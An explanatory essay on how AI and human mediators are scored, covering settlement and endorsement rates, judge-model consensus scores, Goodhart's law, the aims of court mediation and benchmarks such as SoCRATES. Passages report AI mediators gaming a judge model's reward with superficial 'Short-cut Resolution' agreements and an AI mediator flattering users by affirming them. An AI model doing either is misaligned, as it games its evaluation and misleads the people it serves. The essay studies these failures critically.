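# Agreement rates and participant endorsement as measures of AI mediation quality

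## What mediators do and how their work is scored

A mediator helps disputing parties reach their own agreement but has no power to decide for them. People use mediation for divorces, unpaid bills, noisy neighbours, labour contracts and wars. In the past few years, researchers have built AI systems that do parts of this work, and they score those systems mostly by whether the parties agreed and whether participants endorsed the text the system wrote. Courts have similarly scored human mediators for decades by counting settlements. Whether such scores measure good mediation matters to anyone choosing or auditing a human or AI mediator.

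### Mediation and the courts

In mediation, the parties, not the mediator, decide freely whether to settle and on what terms. This principle is called self-determination. A judge, by contrast, hears both sides and rules, and an arbitrator does the same in private, usually because the parties agreed beforehand to accept the ruling. The Hawaii State Judiciary tells litigants that a mediator has no power to impose a settlement, and that a case without one stays on track for trial. Mediators call ending without a settlement an impasse.

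Mediation usually begins with a joint session. As Orange County Superior Court's *Preparing for Mediation* describes it, the mediator explains the process, everyone signs a confidentiality agreement, and each side makes an opening statement without interruption. The mediator then usually calls a caucus, a private meeting with one party. CPR's *What are the Different Forms of Mediation?* explains that parties say things in caucus that they would keep from the other side, often for tactical reasons. The mediator generally has to keep these things confidential. Suppose a seller demands $10,000 but admits in caucus that $8,000 would do, while the buyer admits in a separate caucus to having $9,000 to spend. The mediator now knows that a deal is possible and can steer both sides towards it without revealing either figure. Because the caucuses are private, neither side sees how the mediator steers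 the other.

Courts had practical reasons to adopt mediation. It is generally quicker, cheaper and simpler than litigation, according to the legal information site FindLaw. Mediators on the panel of one federal court, the Eastern District of New York, charge $900 for a first session of up to four hours and $350 for each hour after that, which is little compared with the cost of a trial. Another reason was the view, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *What is Mediation?* quotes from Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, that disputes should end in court only after people have tried the alternatives. Many courts now offer, encourage or order mediation for cases filed with them, which is called court-connected mediation. US federal courts may require it in civil cases, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Alternative Dispute Resolution*. Parties ordered to attend mediation do not have to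 reach an agreement.

The savings from mediation are less certain than its promoters suggest. *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases* (Wissler, 2002) brought together three studies of nine Ohio courts, some of which assigned cases to mediation at random. Early referral shortened cases, but lawyers filed as many motions in mediated cases as in the others, so mediation did not reduce that part of the courts' workload.

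Some lawyers want courts to provide software that acts as the mediator. In *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (CBA National Magazine, 2026), Jason Ward urges Canadian family courts to host AI mediation and argues that almost everything needed already exists.

### Three kinds of AI mediation

Some systems write group statements, short texts meant to express what a group can jointly accept. Participants type in their opinions, and a language model looks for wording that most of them would sign. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, the Habermas Machine. Its personalised reward model predicts from each person's written opinion how much that person would like each draft, and a simulated election picks the winner. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and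 colleagues, 2025) reports on a related method used during a war. In 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders answered questions anonymously online and voted on one another's answers. An algorithm picked out answers likely to win support on every side, a language model condensed them into statements, human experts reviewed the drafts, and the participants took a final vote. Five of the ten resulting statements were addressed to world leaders and five to residents of the region, and each statement won the agreement of at least 84% of the participants on each side. The participants already worked for peace, so the figure doesn't show how the wider populations would have voted.

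Other systems join a live dispute and decide after each message whether to speak. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play an online seller whose customer wants a refund for a basketball jersey. Each side had also posted a bad review of the other. A language model played the customer in every dispute so that the sellers would face comparable anger. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator recruited online, or no mediator. The two sides reached agreement in 29 of 55 disputes with the AI mediator, 27 of 59 with no mediator, and 21 of 50 with a human mediator. Differences of that size could easily be chance. The conversations differed more. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The sellers' negative emotion fell after the AI's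 messages but did not fall significantly after the humans' messages.

The third kind of work may involve no human disputants. Language models play the parties, as "simulated disputants", and researchers watch how an AI mediator handles them. This lets researchers run the same dispute a hundred times with different mediators, without hurting anyone if a mediator is bad. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from 972 real Chinese mediation cases, taken from published casebooks and covering neighbour, labour, divorce and land disputes. Models play the parties from written profiles, the mediator has at most 20 turns, and another model judges whether the dispute is over. A mediator trained on the casebook dialogues resolved 91% of the test cases. It still resolved 68% when the researchers had it choose its strategies at random, which suggests that these simulated parties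 are fairly willing to settle.

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built a system that doesn't fit neatly into these kinds. It talks privately with a single party before the mediation starts, much as a human mediator might in an early caucus.

### Four common scores

Most evaluations of these systems report one or more of four numbers.

| Score | What it records | Example |
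|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | The share of cases or groups in which the parties agree | 29 agreements in 55 disputes give 53% |
| Endorsement rating | Each participant's answer, on a scale, to whether they agree with a proposed statement | Answers of 7, 6, 6, 5 and 1 out of 7 give a mean of 5 |
| Preference over a rival statement | The share of participants who prefer one statement to another | 60 of 100 people pick statement A, which gives 60% |
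| Judge model's consensus score | A language model's estimate of how close the parties' positions are | Three pairs of parties at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.6 |

In legal disputes, the agreement rate is usually called the settlement rate. Endorsement ratings can be reported as a mean or as the percentage of participants who agreed, and readers should check which one they have. The five answers in the table have a mean of 5, and 80% of the group agreed. Neither figure shows that one member rejected the statement outright.

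A preference score ranks statements against each other but doesn't measure whether people would accept any of them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used such a score to compare the Habermas Machine's statements with those of human mediators, and participants preferred the machine's.

Simulations often use a judge model's score because it needs no human answer. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) has a model rate each pair of parties from 0 to 1 on shared goals, common understanding, agreement on terms, cooperative tone and shared decision making, then averages over all pairs. Tone counts as much as terms, so two parties can raise their score by becoming more polite without changing their demands.

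### Why these scores are popular

Agreement rates and participant ratings are easy to collect and available immediately. A court already knows which cases settled, and a website can ask for a rating with one click. In the Ohio studies, parties and attorneys filled in their questionnaires before they left the courthouse. Wissler reported that 72% of the parties found the process very fair and 55% were satisfied with it. To find out whether those parties still thought so a year later, researchers would have had to trace them.

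Evaluators can also ask users of very different programmes the same question, which makes the programmes easy to compare. On Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and X displays a note once enough raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. AI accounts may also write notes, and the same test applies to them. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 AI notes over seven months, of which 18.0% reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of notes by humans.

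Comparing systems on the same measure can still mislead. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied notes that an AI drafts and human contributors then help to revise. The revisions made the notes more helpful, yet these notes reached helpful status less often than notes by humans alone or by AI alone. One important reason was that too few people rated them, so part of the apparent difference in quality came from the number of raters. Ratings can also be too similar to distinguish between conditions. In a charity allocation task that *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes, average satisfaction was 4.5 both in groups with no facilitator and under each of two styles of AI facilitation.

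The best argument for these scores is that they let the parties judge the settlement, since an outsider can rarely tell what it is worth to them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people first agreed on a price, and a confidential AI intermediary then proposed a better version of the deal. The price stayed the same in 73 of 75 proposals, but the AI added terms on matters such as payment dates, transfer fees and paperwork. Both parties accepted in 87% of the pairs, and satisfaction with the final agreement rose. An evaluator who looked only at the price would have seen almost no change. Asking the parties also fits the principle of self-determination, because a mediator scored against an expert's idea of the right outcome has a reason to push people towards it.

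### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All four numbers are proxies, which are easy-to-measure stand-ins for the thing one cares about. For example, a delivery firm that cares whether parcels reach their owners might count the parcels that drivers mark as delivered by noon. The count is a decent guide until the firm starts paying drivers by it. Some drivers then leave parcels unattended to meet the deadline, so the count rises while more parcels go missing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimise for the measure.

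AI mediators are unusually vulnerable to this problem because developers can train or select them directly on the score. For example, a system that picks group statements by predicted endorsement is designed to optimise for endorsement. Wei and colleagues trained their mediator on rewards from an AI judge and describe a pattern they call "Short-cut Resolution", in which mediators reach a superficial agreement without dealing with every party's claims, because the judge will accept it and close the case. In their example, the worse dialogue was shorter, so it scored better on efficiency. The researchers caught the problem because they had separately tracked how each party's attitude shifted during the conversation. Human mediators can have the same incentive. Hale and Gratch paid novice mediators a bonus only when the disputants agreed, although they tied its size to how much of the possible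 joint gain the deal captured.

A proxy can also fail to track its target before anyone optimises for it. Bergen and Kraus had 38 students prepare for a dispute between roommates, some with their AI system and some with professional mediators. The AI affirmed what the student had said 36.6% of the time, against 18.9% for the human mediators. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, so the trust ratings did not reflect these differences. The sample is small, but the direction is worrying, since people who have just heard that they are right may be less willing to compromise.

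### Three suspected failures

For mediation scores the suspicion falls mainly on vague text, pressure and fragile deals.

A mediator can win endorsement by writing vague statements. Almost anyone can sign "the city should take transport seriously", because it commits nobody to anything. "The city should raise parking fees by 10% and spend the money on buses" will lose some signatures but is far more useful to a city council. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, therefore grades statements for specificity from 0 (no clear stance) to 3 (several linked commitments).

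A party may sign an agreement under pressure, because the mediator pushed them to in a private meeting, because the other side could wait longer, or because it was late and they wanted to go home. The agreement rate includes all of these as successes. Of the parties who settled in the Ohio programmes, 78% called the settlement very or somewhat fair, so roughly one in five did not. This does not prove that they were pressured, since people also accept poor terms when the alternatives are worse, but the agreement rate does not distinguish settling under pressure from settling for lack of a better option.

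Some agreements look sound when they are made but fail later, for example because the buyer stops paying or the neighbours end up back in court. An agreement is durable if the parties keep it and the dispute stays resolved months or years afterwards. A form filled in at the courthouse comes too early to record this.

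## Deciding what good mediation should achieve before choosing a measure

Vague text, pressure and fragile deals count as failures only if they defeat a purpose that mediation is meant to serve. A court administrator who cares only about shortening the list of waiting cases has no reason to object when a tired plaintiff signs a poor deal, as long as the plaintiff doesn't return to court. Other people have different aims for mediation, so the same mediator can look excellent or poor depending on whose aim the evaluator adopts.

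### One dispute and seven goals

Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for $3,000 in unpaid rent. The tenant withheld the money because of mould in the bedroom, which the landlord blames on wet laundry. Other flats in the building have mould too.

Mediator A puts the two in separate rooms after five minutes. She tells the tenant that judges rarely excuse unpaid rent, and the landlord that a trial would cost more than the rent at stake. Ninety minutes later they sign a deal. The tenant will pay $1,500 and move out within a month, and neither will discuss the mould with anyone.

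Mediator B keeps them at one table for three hours. The tenant explains that her son's asthma has got worse, and the landlord, who hadn't known about the boy, promises to have the walls inspected. They can't agree about the rent, so the session ends in an impasse and a judge will hear the case in March.

The agreement rate gives A one success out of one and B none. Judged by all seven goals, the comparison looks different.

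| Goal | Who presses for it | Which mediator does better here |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the case | Courts with long waiting lists, and parties who want to stop paying lawyers | A |
| Free choice by the parties | Early supporters of court mediation | Probably B, since A's tenant decided after hearing only A's forecast |
| A process that feels fair | Litigants, and researchers who study how they react to courts | B, since each side told its story to the other |
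| A fair outcome | Legal critics of settlement | Unclear until someone works out what the tenant owed |
| Better relations | Mediators who want people in conflict to understand each other | B |
| A lasting solution | Courts that want fewer return visits, and parties who must go on dealing with each other | Perhaps A, if the tenant pays and leaves |
| Protection of people outside the room | Critics who think courts serve the public as well as the parties | B, since the neighbours may hear about the mould in court |

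If the judge orders the tenant to pay the full $3,000 in March, A will have got her better terms than B did, even though B listened to her more. Asking the tenant to rate the mediators wouldn't settle the matter either. She might rate A highly that afternoon out of relief, then change her mind when she sees what other flats cost.

### Free choice by the parties

Self-determination covers more than the right to refuse a deal. According to Welsh (2001), in *Making Deals in Court-Connected Mediation*, early supporters of court mediation meant that the parties would participate actively and directly, choose the standards for judging a solution, create the options, and control the final decision to settle. A signed agreement is evidence only of that final control, and weak evidence if someone applied pressure. Mediator A's tenant could have walked out, but A chose the standard, which was what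 a judge would probably do, and the tenant never heard the landlord's side of the bargaining.

The Habermas Machine divides the work similarly. Participants criticise a draft and vote, but the model writes every option they vote on.

Court mediation has moved far from the early ideal. Welsh reported that in ordinary civil cases, lawyers dominated the sessions and their clients played little or no part. Mediators increasingly skipped or shortened the joint session, and surprisingly few settlements included anything except money. More than twenty years later, *Lawyers' Client-Inclusive Negotiations* (Welsh and Shestowsky, 2024–25) still lists this lawyer-led style, conducted mostly in caucus, among the models that courts use frequently.

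Litigants seem to want to be present when their cases are being resolved. Shestowsky surveyed litigants in three state courts before they had used any procedure to resolve their cases, and asked how attractive they found eight possible procedures. Their favourites included mediation, trial by a judge, and negotiation between lawyers with the clients present. They found negotiation significantly less attractive when it excluded them. They appeared indifferent to whether a mediator took part, which suggests that their own presence mattered more to them than the mediator's.

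This only partly supports self-determination as a goal. The survey described mediation as a conversation that includes the clients, led by someone who helps them talk, but many courts offer something else. It also recorded what people expected to like before they had tried it. Judge trials were popular even though they give the parties no control over the result, which suggests that many litigants want to attend and be heard more than they want to write the terms themselves.

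### A process that feels fair

"Procedural justice" is researchers' term for people's sense that a process was fair. Drawing on research on it, Welsh argues that disputants want to tell their story in their own way, to feel that the mediator has considered it and is trying to be fair, and to be treated with dignity. These perceptions affect whether people think the outcome is fair, comply with it, and regard the court as legitimate. So even a court that only wants cases to stay closed has a reason to care whether disputants feel fairly treated.

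Researchers offer two explanations for why people care so much about being heard. One is that speaking gives them a chance to influence the result. The other is that a court-appointed or court-approved mediator represents legal authority, so people take respectful treatment from the mediator as a sign that society values them. If people care about influence, an AI mediator that takes account of their story might satisfy them as well as a human would. But if they care about being valued, they may feel that a court that assigns them a chatbot doesn't think their case deserves a person.

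Mediation can provide procedural justice without self-determination. Welsh concludes that procedural justice is potentially compatible with lawyers doing most of the talking, mediators giving their opinion of a case, and settlements for money alone, if mediators handle these well. A client with a good lawyer may feel fully heard without having chosen the standards or come up with any of the options.

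Relying on participants' sense of fairness also carries a risk. A respectful process makes people think better of the outcome, so a mediator who listens well could win acceptance for terms that an informed outsider would call poor. An AI mediator could easily exploit this by often telling people they are right, as Bergen and Kraus's system did, and might score well for it on a questionnaire about whether people felt heard.

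### What Maryland's courts measured

Some courts have looked well beyond settlement. In a statewide evaluation of alternative dispute resolution (ADR, the umbrella term for mediation and other substitutes for trial), the Maryland Judiciary measured six outcomes:

- each participant's attitude toward the other
- their sense of empowerment and of having a voice in the process
- their sense of responsibility for the situation
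- their belief that the conflict was over
- their satisfaction with the judicial system
- how likely they were to return to court to have the result enforced

The researchers compared people who had been through ADR, including those whose session had ended without agreement, with an equivalent group who had been through the ordinary court process. In a case like Mediator B's, the Maryland design could detect whether three hours of mediation had improved how the landlord and tenant saw each other. A settlement count would record only that they had not reached an agreement.

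The six outcomes cover relations, perceived fairness and lasting solutions reasonably well, but they don't cover whether the terms were actually fair or how they affected anyone outside the case.

### Fair outcomes and people outside the room

The classic argument for worrying about those two gaps comes from *Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984), which predates most court mediation programmes. Fiss argued that courts should neither encourage nor praise settlement. He compared settlement to plea bargaining in criminal cases, which clears the docket but may not deliver justice.

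Fiss first argued that differences in wealth distort settlements. Suppose a worker has a claim worth $50,000 at trial, and the trial would cost her $15,000. Her employer can work this out and offer $35,000, so she bears the cost of a trial that never happens. She may also need cash at once, or lack the information to estimate what her claim is worth. Fiss accepted that wealth distorts trials too, but he argued that a judge can reduce the effect by asking questions, calling witnesses and inviting outsiders to take part, whereas in bargaining the inequality is accepted as given.

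Consent is harder to establish when the person who signs represents others. A union president may settle to protect his own position, and a chief executive may settle to keep embarrassing facts from shareholders. Some groups can't consent at all, such as Fiss's example of everyone who bought a Cuisinart food processor between 1972 and 1982, who were grouped together only to make a lawsuit large enough to interest lawyers.

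Settlements can also make later disputes harder for a court to handle. In 1960 a judge had to decide whether to relax a settlement that had governed American meat packers since 1920. The judge had no trial findings to consult and so had to reconstruct what the danger had been forty years earlier.

Fiss's broadest claim was that judges exist to interpret the constitution and statutes and to bring reality into line with them, and that a private deal takes away their chance to do so. A ruling on who is responsible for mould might guide other landlords and tenants, but Mediator A's deal can't because it is confidential.

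Carrie Menkel-Meadow answered in 1995 by defending settlement, though her title limited the defence to "some cases". As Welsh summarises it, parties who settle can express needs that a court would ignore, choose from a wider range of remedies, and avoid a law they find unjust or unsuited to their situation. For instance, a judge can reduce the tenant's debt but is unlikely to offer her a drier flat upstairs. In *Three Things To Be Against* (2010), Moffitt calls for more nuance than either side's slogans allow. He describes "ADR evangelists" who think opposing settlement makes as little sense as opposing progress.

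A more practical reply is that Fiss compared settlement with a full trial, which is rare. Roughly two-thirds of cases settle and rulings on motions resolve most of the rest, according to research that Welsh and Shestowsky cite. A mediated deal therefore usually replaces a deal between lawyers, and only occasionally a trial. Fiss could answer that the scarcity of trials is what worried him, but a mediation programme can't make trials more common by settling fewer cases if lawyers then settle those cases anyway.

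These replies limit the scope of Fiss's argument but do not refute it. The argument is strong where one side is much richer or the result affects many people, as in his examples of police brutality and school desegregation, but weak in a quarrel between two neighbours of similar means. Fiss himself objected to settlement as an indiscriminate practice and did not want to force anyone to litigate. A rising settlement rate may therefore be a good sign in a court that hears neighbours' quarrels and a bad sign in one that hears injured workers' claims against large employers.

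Lawmakers have sometimes tried to protect people outside a settlement directly. In US government antitrust cases, the Tunney Act requires a judge to decide whether a proposed settlement is in the public interest. Fiss complained that the act gives judges almost no guidance on how to decide. A measure of mediation quality that included "public interest" without defining it would have the same problem.

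### What consensus-writing AI should aim for

Critics of AI systems that write group statements complain, much as Fiss does, that the designers took agreement as the goal without asking what discussion is for. Most of this criticism concerns the Habermas Machine, which its designers named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* describes his idea of rational communication as aimed at mutual understanding, not simply at success.

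Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. On his reading, Habermas thought that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but may finish without it, and that whatever they decide stays open to challenge. He says the machine makes agreement the necessary end of deliberation and leaves no room for the conclusion that two positions are irreconcilable. He also objects that participants write and rank alone, so nobody has to defend a view against another person's reasons. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises related doubts about the nature of the agreement such a system generates and the system's effect on human autonomy.

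Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a similar case in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He objects that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect, trust or empathise with those they disagreed with. Without that, Sætra argues, a reader can't tell whether the machine eased the underlying tension or only found wording that hid it. He also worries that people who see the AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

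Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in their 2024 paper. They wrote that people may endorse a statement because it reports the result of a fair discussion, including a "settled disagreement", and not because it matches their own view. They also argued that common ground is worth finding even when differences remain, because it comes before collective action. In a later essay, Tessler and colleagues say that a useful statement might read "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and set the agenda for the next discussion.

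The defence based on settled disagreement is plausible, but the endorsement rating can't confirm it. Participants were asked, "do you personally agree with this statement?" Someone who thought the statement was a fair report of a divided group, but disagreed with its conclusion, had no obvious way to say so. Answers to a separate survey question partly support the defence. In a third of rounds, participants said their own original opinion still expressed their view better than the group's final statement did. Many people evidently kept their own position, but this doesn't show that they also endorsed the statement. Adding the question "Does this fairly describe where the group agrees and disagrees?" alongside the existing one would separate judgements of fairness from personal agreement.

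The claim about collective action has less evidence behind it. The experiments ended with surveys, and no group had to act on its statement. People also act together without agreeing on substance. A parliament can pass a law by one vote, and the losing side will usually obey it because both sides accept the voting procedure. The claim is more plausible when the joint action is issuing a text. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders who addressed statements to world leaders needed wording that both sides would sign, so endorsement was close to their goal.

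Palomo Hernández overstates his case in places. The machine always produces a statement, but the statement can describe a disagreement, and participants can rate it badly. He calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction, but he relies on a 2022 predecessor that could average predicted approval. The 2024 system runs a simulated ranked-choice election instead. Nothing in the software makes the result final, either. In the later essay, statements are proposals that people may revise or reject, so much depends on what the organiser does with them.

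His point about missing argument stands. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation may lose nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships. They found that groups moved closer together after using the machine, but not after only reading and rating one another's opinions. The people in that comparison couldn't reply to each other either, so the experiment doesn't show how the machine would compare with a live discussion. His objection also applies to human mediators who meet mainly with each side separately.

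Sætra's complaint is also mostly right. According to the later essay, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, which partly answers the complaint, but learning what opponents think is different from respecting them. Researchers could measure respect without much trouble. Maryland's evaluators asked people about their attitude toward the other participant, and an online experiment could ask the same question before and after a session.

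Two further proposals would hold consensus-writing AI to a stricter standard than average endorsement. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) calls for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every possible group, so that they can avoid the statements they disagree with most. A system can treat minorities well on average and still fail this test in a single group where four members outvote the fifth. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws on the critics to argue that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents what they said. The Habermas Machine's critique round already lets people contest a draft. Tracing is harder because participants can see a statement but not how the model predicted their preferences. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people those predictions during the discussion so that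 they can correct mistakes.

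## How to read an agreement rate

Two programmes that both report an agreement rate of 80% may have counted quite different things. Anyone reading such a figure should ask four questions:

1. Agreement out of which cases?
2. Compared with what?
3. Judged by whom?
4. On which issues?

In research on courts, the first two questions cause most of the problems. Courts choose which cases go to mediation, and they can't rerun the same lawsuit without a mediator. Simulated disputes can avoid both problems, but the last two questions matter more there because a judge model usually scores how far the parties agreed.

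### Agreement out of which cases?

Wissler (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases*, collected previously reported settlement rates. In small claims courts, where people sue over modest sums and usually have no lawyer, most rates were between 47% and 78%. In courts that hear larger civil cases, most were between 27% and 63%. The lowest rate was 13% and the highest was 95%. A programme that settles half its cases would therefore be near the bottom of the usual range for small claims but in the upper half for larger cases.

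Settlement rates vary partly because courts send mediators different kinds of cases. Small-claims defendants who admitted owing some of the money were generally more likely to settle than those who denied owing anything. In larger cases, settlement was more likely when the two sides' positions started closer together. A court can therefore raise its settlement rate by sending mediators its easier cases. Some small-claims programmes also took only cases in which both sides had turned up for trial, so defendants who ignored the lawsuit were not counted.

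Many disputes drop out before reaching a mediator. In 1978 the US Department of Justice opened three experimental Neighborhood Justice Centers, in Atlanta, Kansas City and Los Angeles. They mediated disputes between neighbours, relatives, tenants and landlords, and customers and shops. *Neighborhood Justice Centers Field Test* (Cook, Roehl and Sheppard, 1980) tracked the first 3,947 cases.

| What happened | Share of all cases |
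|---|---|
| A hearing took place and resolved the dispute | 28.5% |
| A hearing took place but did not resolve it | 6.4% |
| The dispute ended before any hearing | 16.5% |
| No hearing took place and the dispute continued | 48.7% |

The centres resolved 82% of the cases that had a hearing, but only 45% of all cases. The 82% is slightly too high as an agreement rate, because an arbitrator decided the outcome in 1.8% of hearings. The most common reason for failure was that the other side refused to take part, which happened in about a quarter of all cases.

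Readers can easily confuse the agreement rate among mediated cases with the rate among all referred cases. Resolution Systems Institute, which publishes summaries of mediation research, writes that 35% of the referred cases went to mediation, that 82% of those ended in agreement, and that this made an overall rate of 45%. But 82% of 35% is 29%. The other 16 percentage points are disputes that ended before a hearing, sometimes after staff made a series of phone calls and sometimes with no help.

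The kind of dispute also affected the centres' results. Hearings ended in agreement 95% of the time in Kansas City, 81% in Atlanta and 66% in Los Angeles. Kansas City handled mainly personal quarrels, while Los Angeles handled mainly disputes about money, goods and housing. Across all three centres, hearings resolved 90% of the assault and harassment cases between couples but only 66% of the disputes between customers and shops. Many of the shop disputes had already ended before a hearing, which probably left the mediators with the harder ones. Because the centres handled such different disputes, we can't tell from their agreement rates whether Los Angeles had worse mediators than Kansas City.

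Settlements can also come long after the mediator has gone home. Vidal, Kaasa and Harmon studied 4,083 civil cases that a court in Washington, DC, had assigned to mediation. According to Resolution Systems Institute's *General Civil*, 45% settled before mediation, 12% at it and 21% afterwards. The court could truthfully report any of four rates:

- 12% of assigned cases settled at mediation
- 29% of the cases that attended mediation settled there
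- 77% of the cases that attended settled at some point
- 78% of assigned cases settled at some point

The 12% may understate what the programme achieved, since having a mediation scheduled may push lawyers to start talking. The 78% almost certainly overstates it, because many of these cases would have settled in any court. A reader needs to know what happens to similar cases without mediation to choose between the two figures.

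### Compared with what?

Hartley (2002), in *Alternative dispute resolution in civil justice systems*, studied 627 mediated cases and 1,400 unmediated ones in a Georgia county, under the name "Mountain County". Only 34% of the mediated cases settled in mediation, but 68% settled in some way, compared with 59% of the unmediated cases. Resolution Systems Institute lists these figures under the title of an Iowa evaluation, but they come from Hartley's book.

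If the two groups were otherwise alike, mediation raised the settlement rate by 9 points, from 59% to 68%, which is about 56 extra settlements. About 213 cases settled in mediation, so roughly three in four of them would have settled anyway. A programme that credited mediation with all 213 settlements would be claiming nearly four times its real effect.

However, the two groups of cases probably differed. The courts never referred more than 6% of their cases to mediation, and they did not choose them at random. Of the mediated cases, 11.2% went to trial, compared with 5.4% of the others. The remaining 21% of mediated cases and 36% of unmediated cases ended some other way. Many of these were presumably default judgments, which a court enters when the defendant never responds. A court has little reason to send such a case to a mediator, and the case can't settle if only one side has responded.

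Leaving those cases out reverses the result. Among cases that either settled or went to trial, 86% of the mediated ones settled, compared with 92% of the unmediated ones, so mediation now seems to reduce settlement by 6 percentage points. This comparison may mislead too, because judges may have sent mediators the disputes that looked hardest to settle. The same figures could arise whether mediation helped or hurt, so they provide little evidence of its effect in Georgia.

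Dwyan (2003) found a similar reversal in how long cases took in Lake County, Indiana. In one courtroom, the median mediated case took more than twice as long as the median unmediated case. Once Dwyan removed uncontested and easily settled cases, mediated cases finished about four months sooner than unmediated ones.

Random assignment deals with this problem. A court randomly sends some eligible cases to mediation, then compares all the cases in both groups, including those whose parties never attended. Comparing only those who attended would bring the bias back, since people willing to attend are probably more willing to settle. Anderson and Pi (2004) compared whole groups in a Californian pilot, although only some of its courts used random assignment. In San Diego and Los Angeles, trial rates were 24% to 30% lower for cases in the program.

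Wissler found eight studies of larger civil cases that compared settlement or trial rates with and without mediation. Four found somewhat more settlements or fewer trials with mediation, and the other four found no difference. The better studies were the four that assigned cases at random, and three of those found an effect.

Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* pooled 20 comparisons, with similar results. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the average effect on settlement was +0.11 overall and +0.12 in the ten randomised comparisons. In the eight that used litigated cases eligible for mediation as the comparison group, the average was only +0.02, which could easily be due to chance. Mediation probably produces some settlements that would not otherwise happen, but far fewer than a settlement rate suggests.

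### How SoCRATES builds in a baseline

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, built a benchmark that runs each simulated dispute both with and without a mediator. It works in five steps:

1. An AI agent searches the web for real disputes in eight areas, such as healthcare, business contracts and international relations. A second model rewrites each one with fictional names, two parties and up to four issues. One New York hospital closure became a negotiation between a hospital owner and a regulator about emergency care, investment in nearby hospitals, protection for staff and who should answer for earlier cuts.
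2. Simulated disputants argue the case three times without a mediator. The researchers keep it only if all three attempts end in an impasse, either because a party walks away or because 100 turns pass without a deal. They collected 40 disputes this way, five from each area.
3. The researchers make 14 altered versions of each dispute, changing one thing at a time. They might add a third party, for example, or make both parties quick to anger.
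4. Each version runs with and without the AI mediator. The mediator can read the background and the conversation but not the parties' private aims, and it decides after every turn whether to speak.
5. A judge model reads the finished conversation and rates agreement on each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them over the issues.

They then calculate the consensus gain, which is the share of the disagreement left without a mediator that disappears when a mediator is present:

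**Consensus gain = (score with mediator − score without) ÷ (1 − score without) × 100**

Suppose the parties reach 0.40 on their own and 0.60 with a mediator. The mediator has closed 0.20 of the 0.60 gap to full agreement, so the gain is 33. A rise from 0.70 to 0.90 is also 0.20, but it closes two-thirds of the gap, so the gain is 67. Hartley's settlement rates give a gain of 22, because 41 of every 100 cases did not settle without mediation, and mediation would have settled 9 of them.

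The best of the eight AI mediators, GPT-5.4-mini, had an average gain of 34.4, and the worst had 15.7. The kind of dispute mattered even more than the choice of mediator. Averaged over all eight, the gain was 41.3 in transactional disputes, such as those between buyers and sellers, but only 16.6 in disputes within an organisation. Testing a mediator only on sales disputes would therefore make it look better than it is across other kinds of dispute, and Yun and colleagues point out that earlier test sets consist largely of sales disputes. The two mediators that intervened most often had the lowest average gains.

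These figures aren't an upper limit on what AI mediators can do. Yun and colleagues describe all eight models they tested as frontier models, but those from OpenAI and Google were smaller models. The study used the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only for other tasks.

### What a gain of 34 does and doesn't mean

A mediator can have a gain of 34 without settling 34% of disputes. If one mediator moves ten disputes from 0.40 to 0.60, its average gain is 33, but none of the disputes has settled. If another settles three of the ten completely and leaves the rest where they were, its average gain is 30. A court would much prefer the second mediator, despite its lower score. Reporting the share of disputes that ended in full agreement alongside the average gain would distinguish these cases.

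The score also can't be compared with a court's settlement rate, because it comes from harder disputes. Courts send mediators many cases that would settle anyway, whereas Yun and colleagues tried to remove all of those.

The researchers' filter may not remove every dispute that can settle without a mediator. A simulated dispute that settles on its own in 30% of runs will still fail three times in a row, and so pass the filter, about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). If one of those failed runs then serves as the baseline, even a mediator who never speaks could show a gain, because the next run may go better by chance. The risk is greatest for the 40 original disputes, since the altered versions need new runs without a mediator. To check for it, the researchers could run each dispute a fourth time without a mediator and score that run as if one had been present. Any average gain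 above zero would come from the filter.

Gains also stop at 100, but losses can be much larger. If the parties reach 0.95 on their own and 0.90 with a mediator, the gain is −100. The same drop from 0.40 to 0.35 gives about −8. A few disputes that were already nearly settled can therefore drag down a mediator's average.

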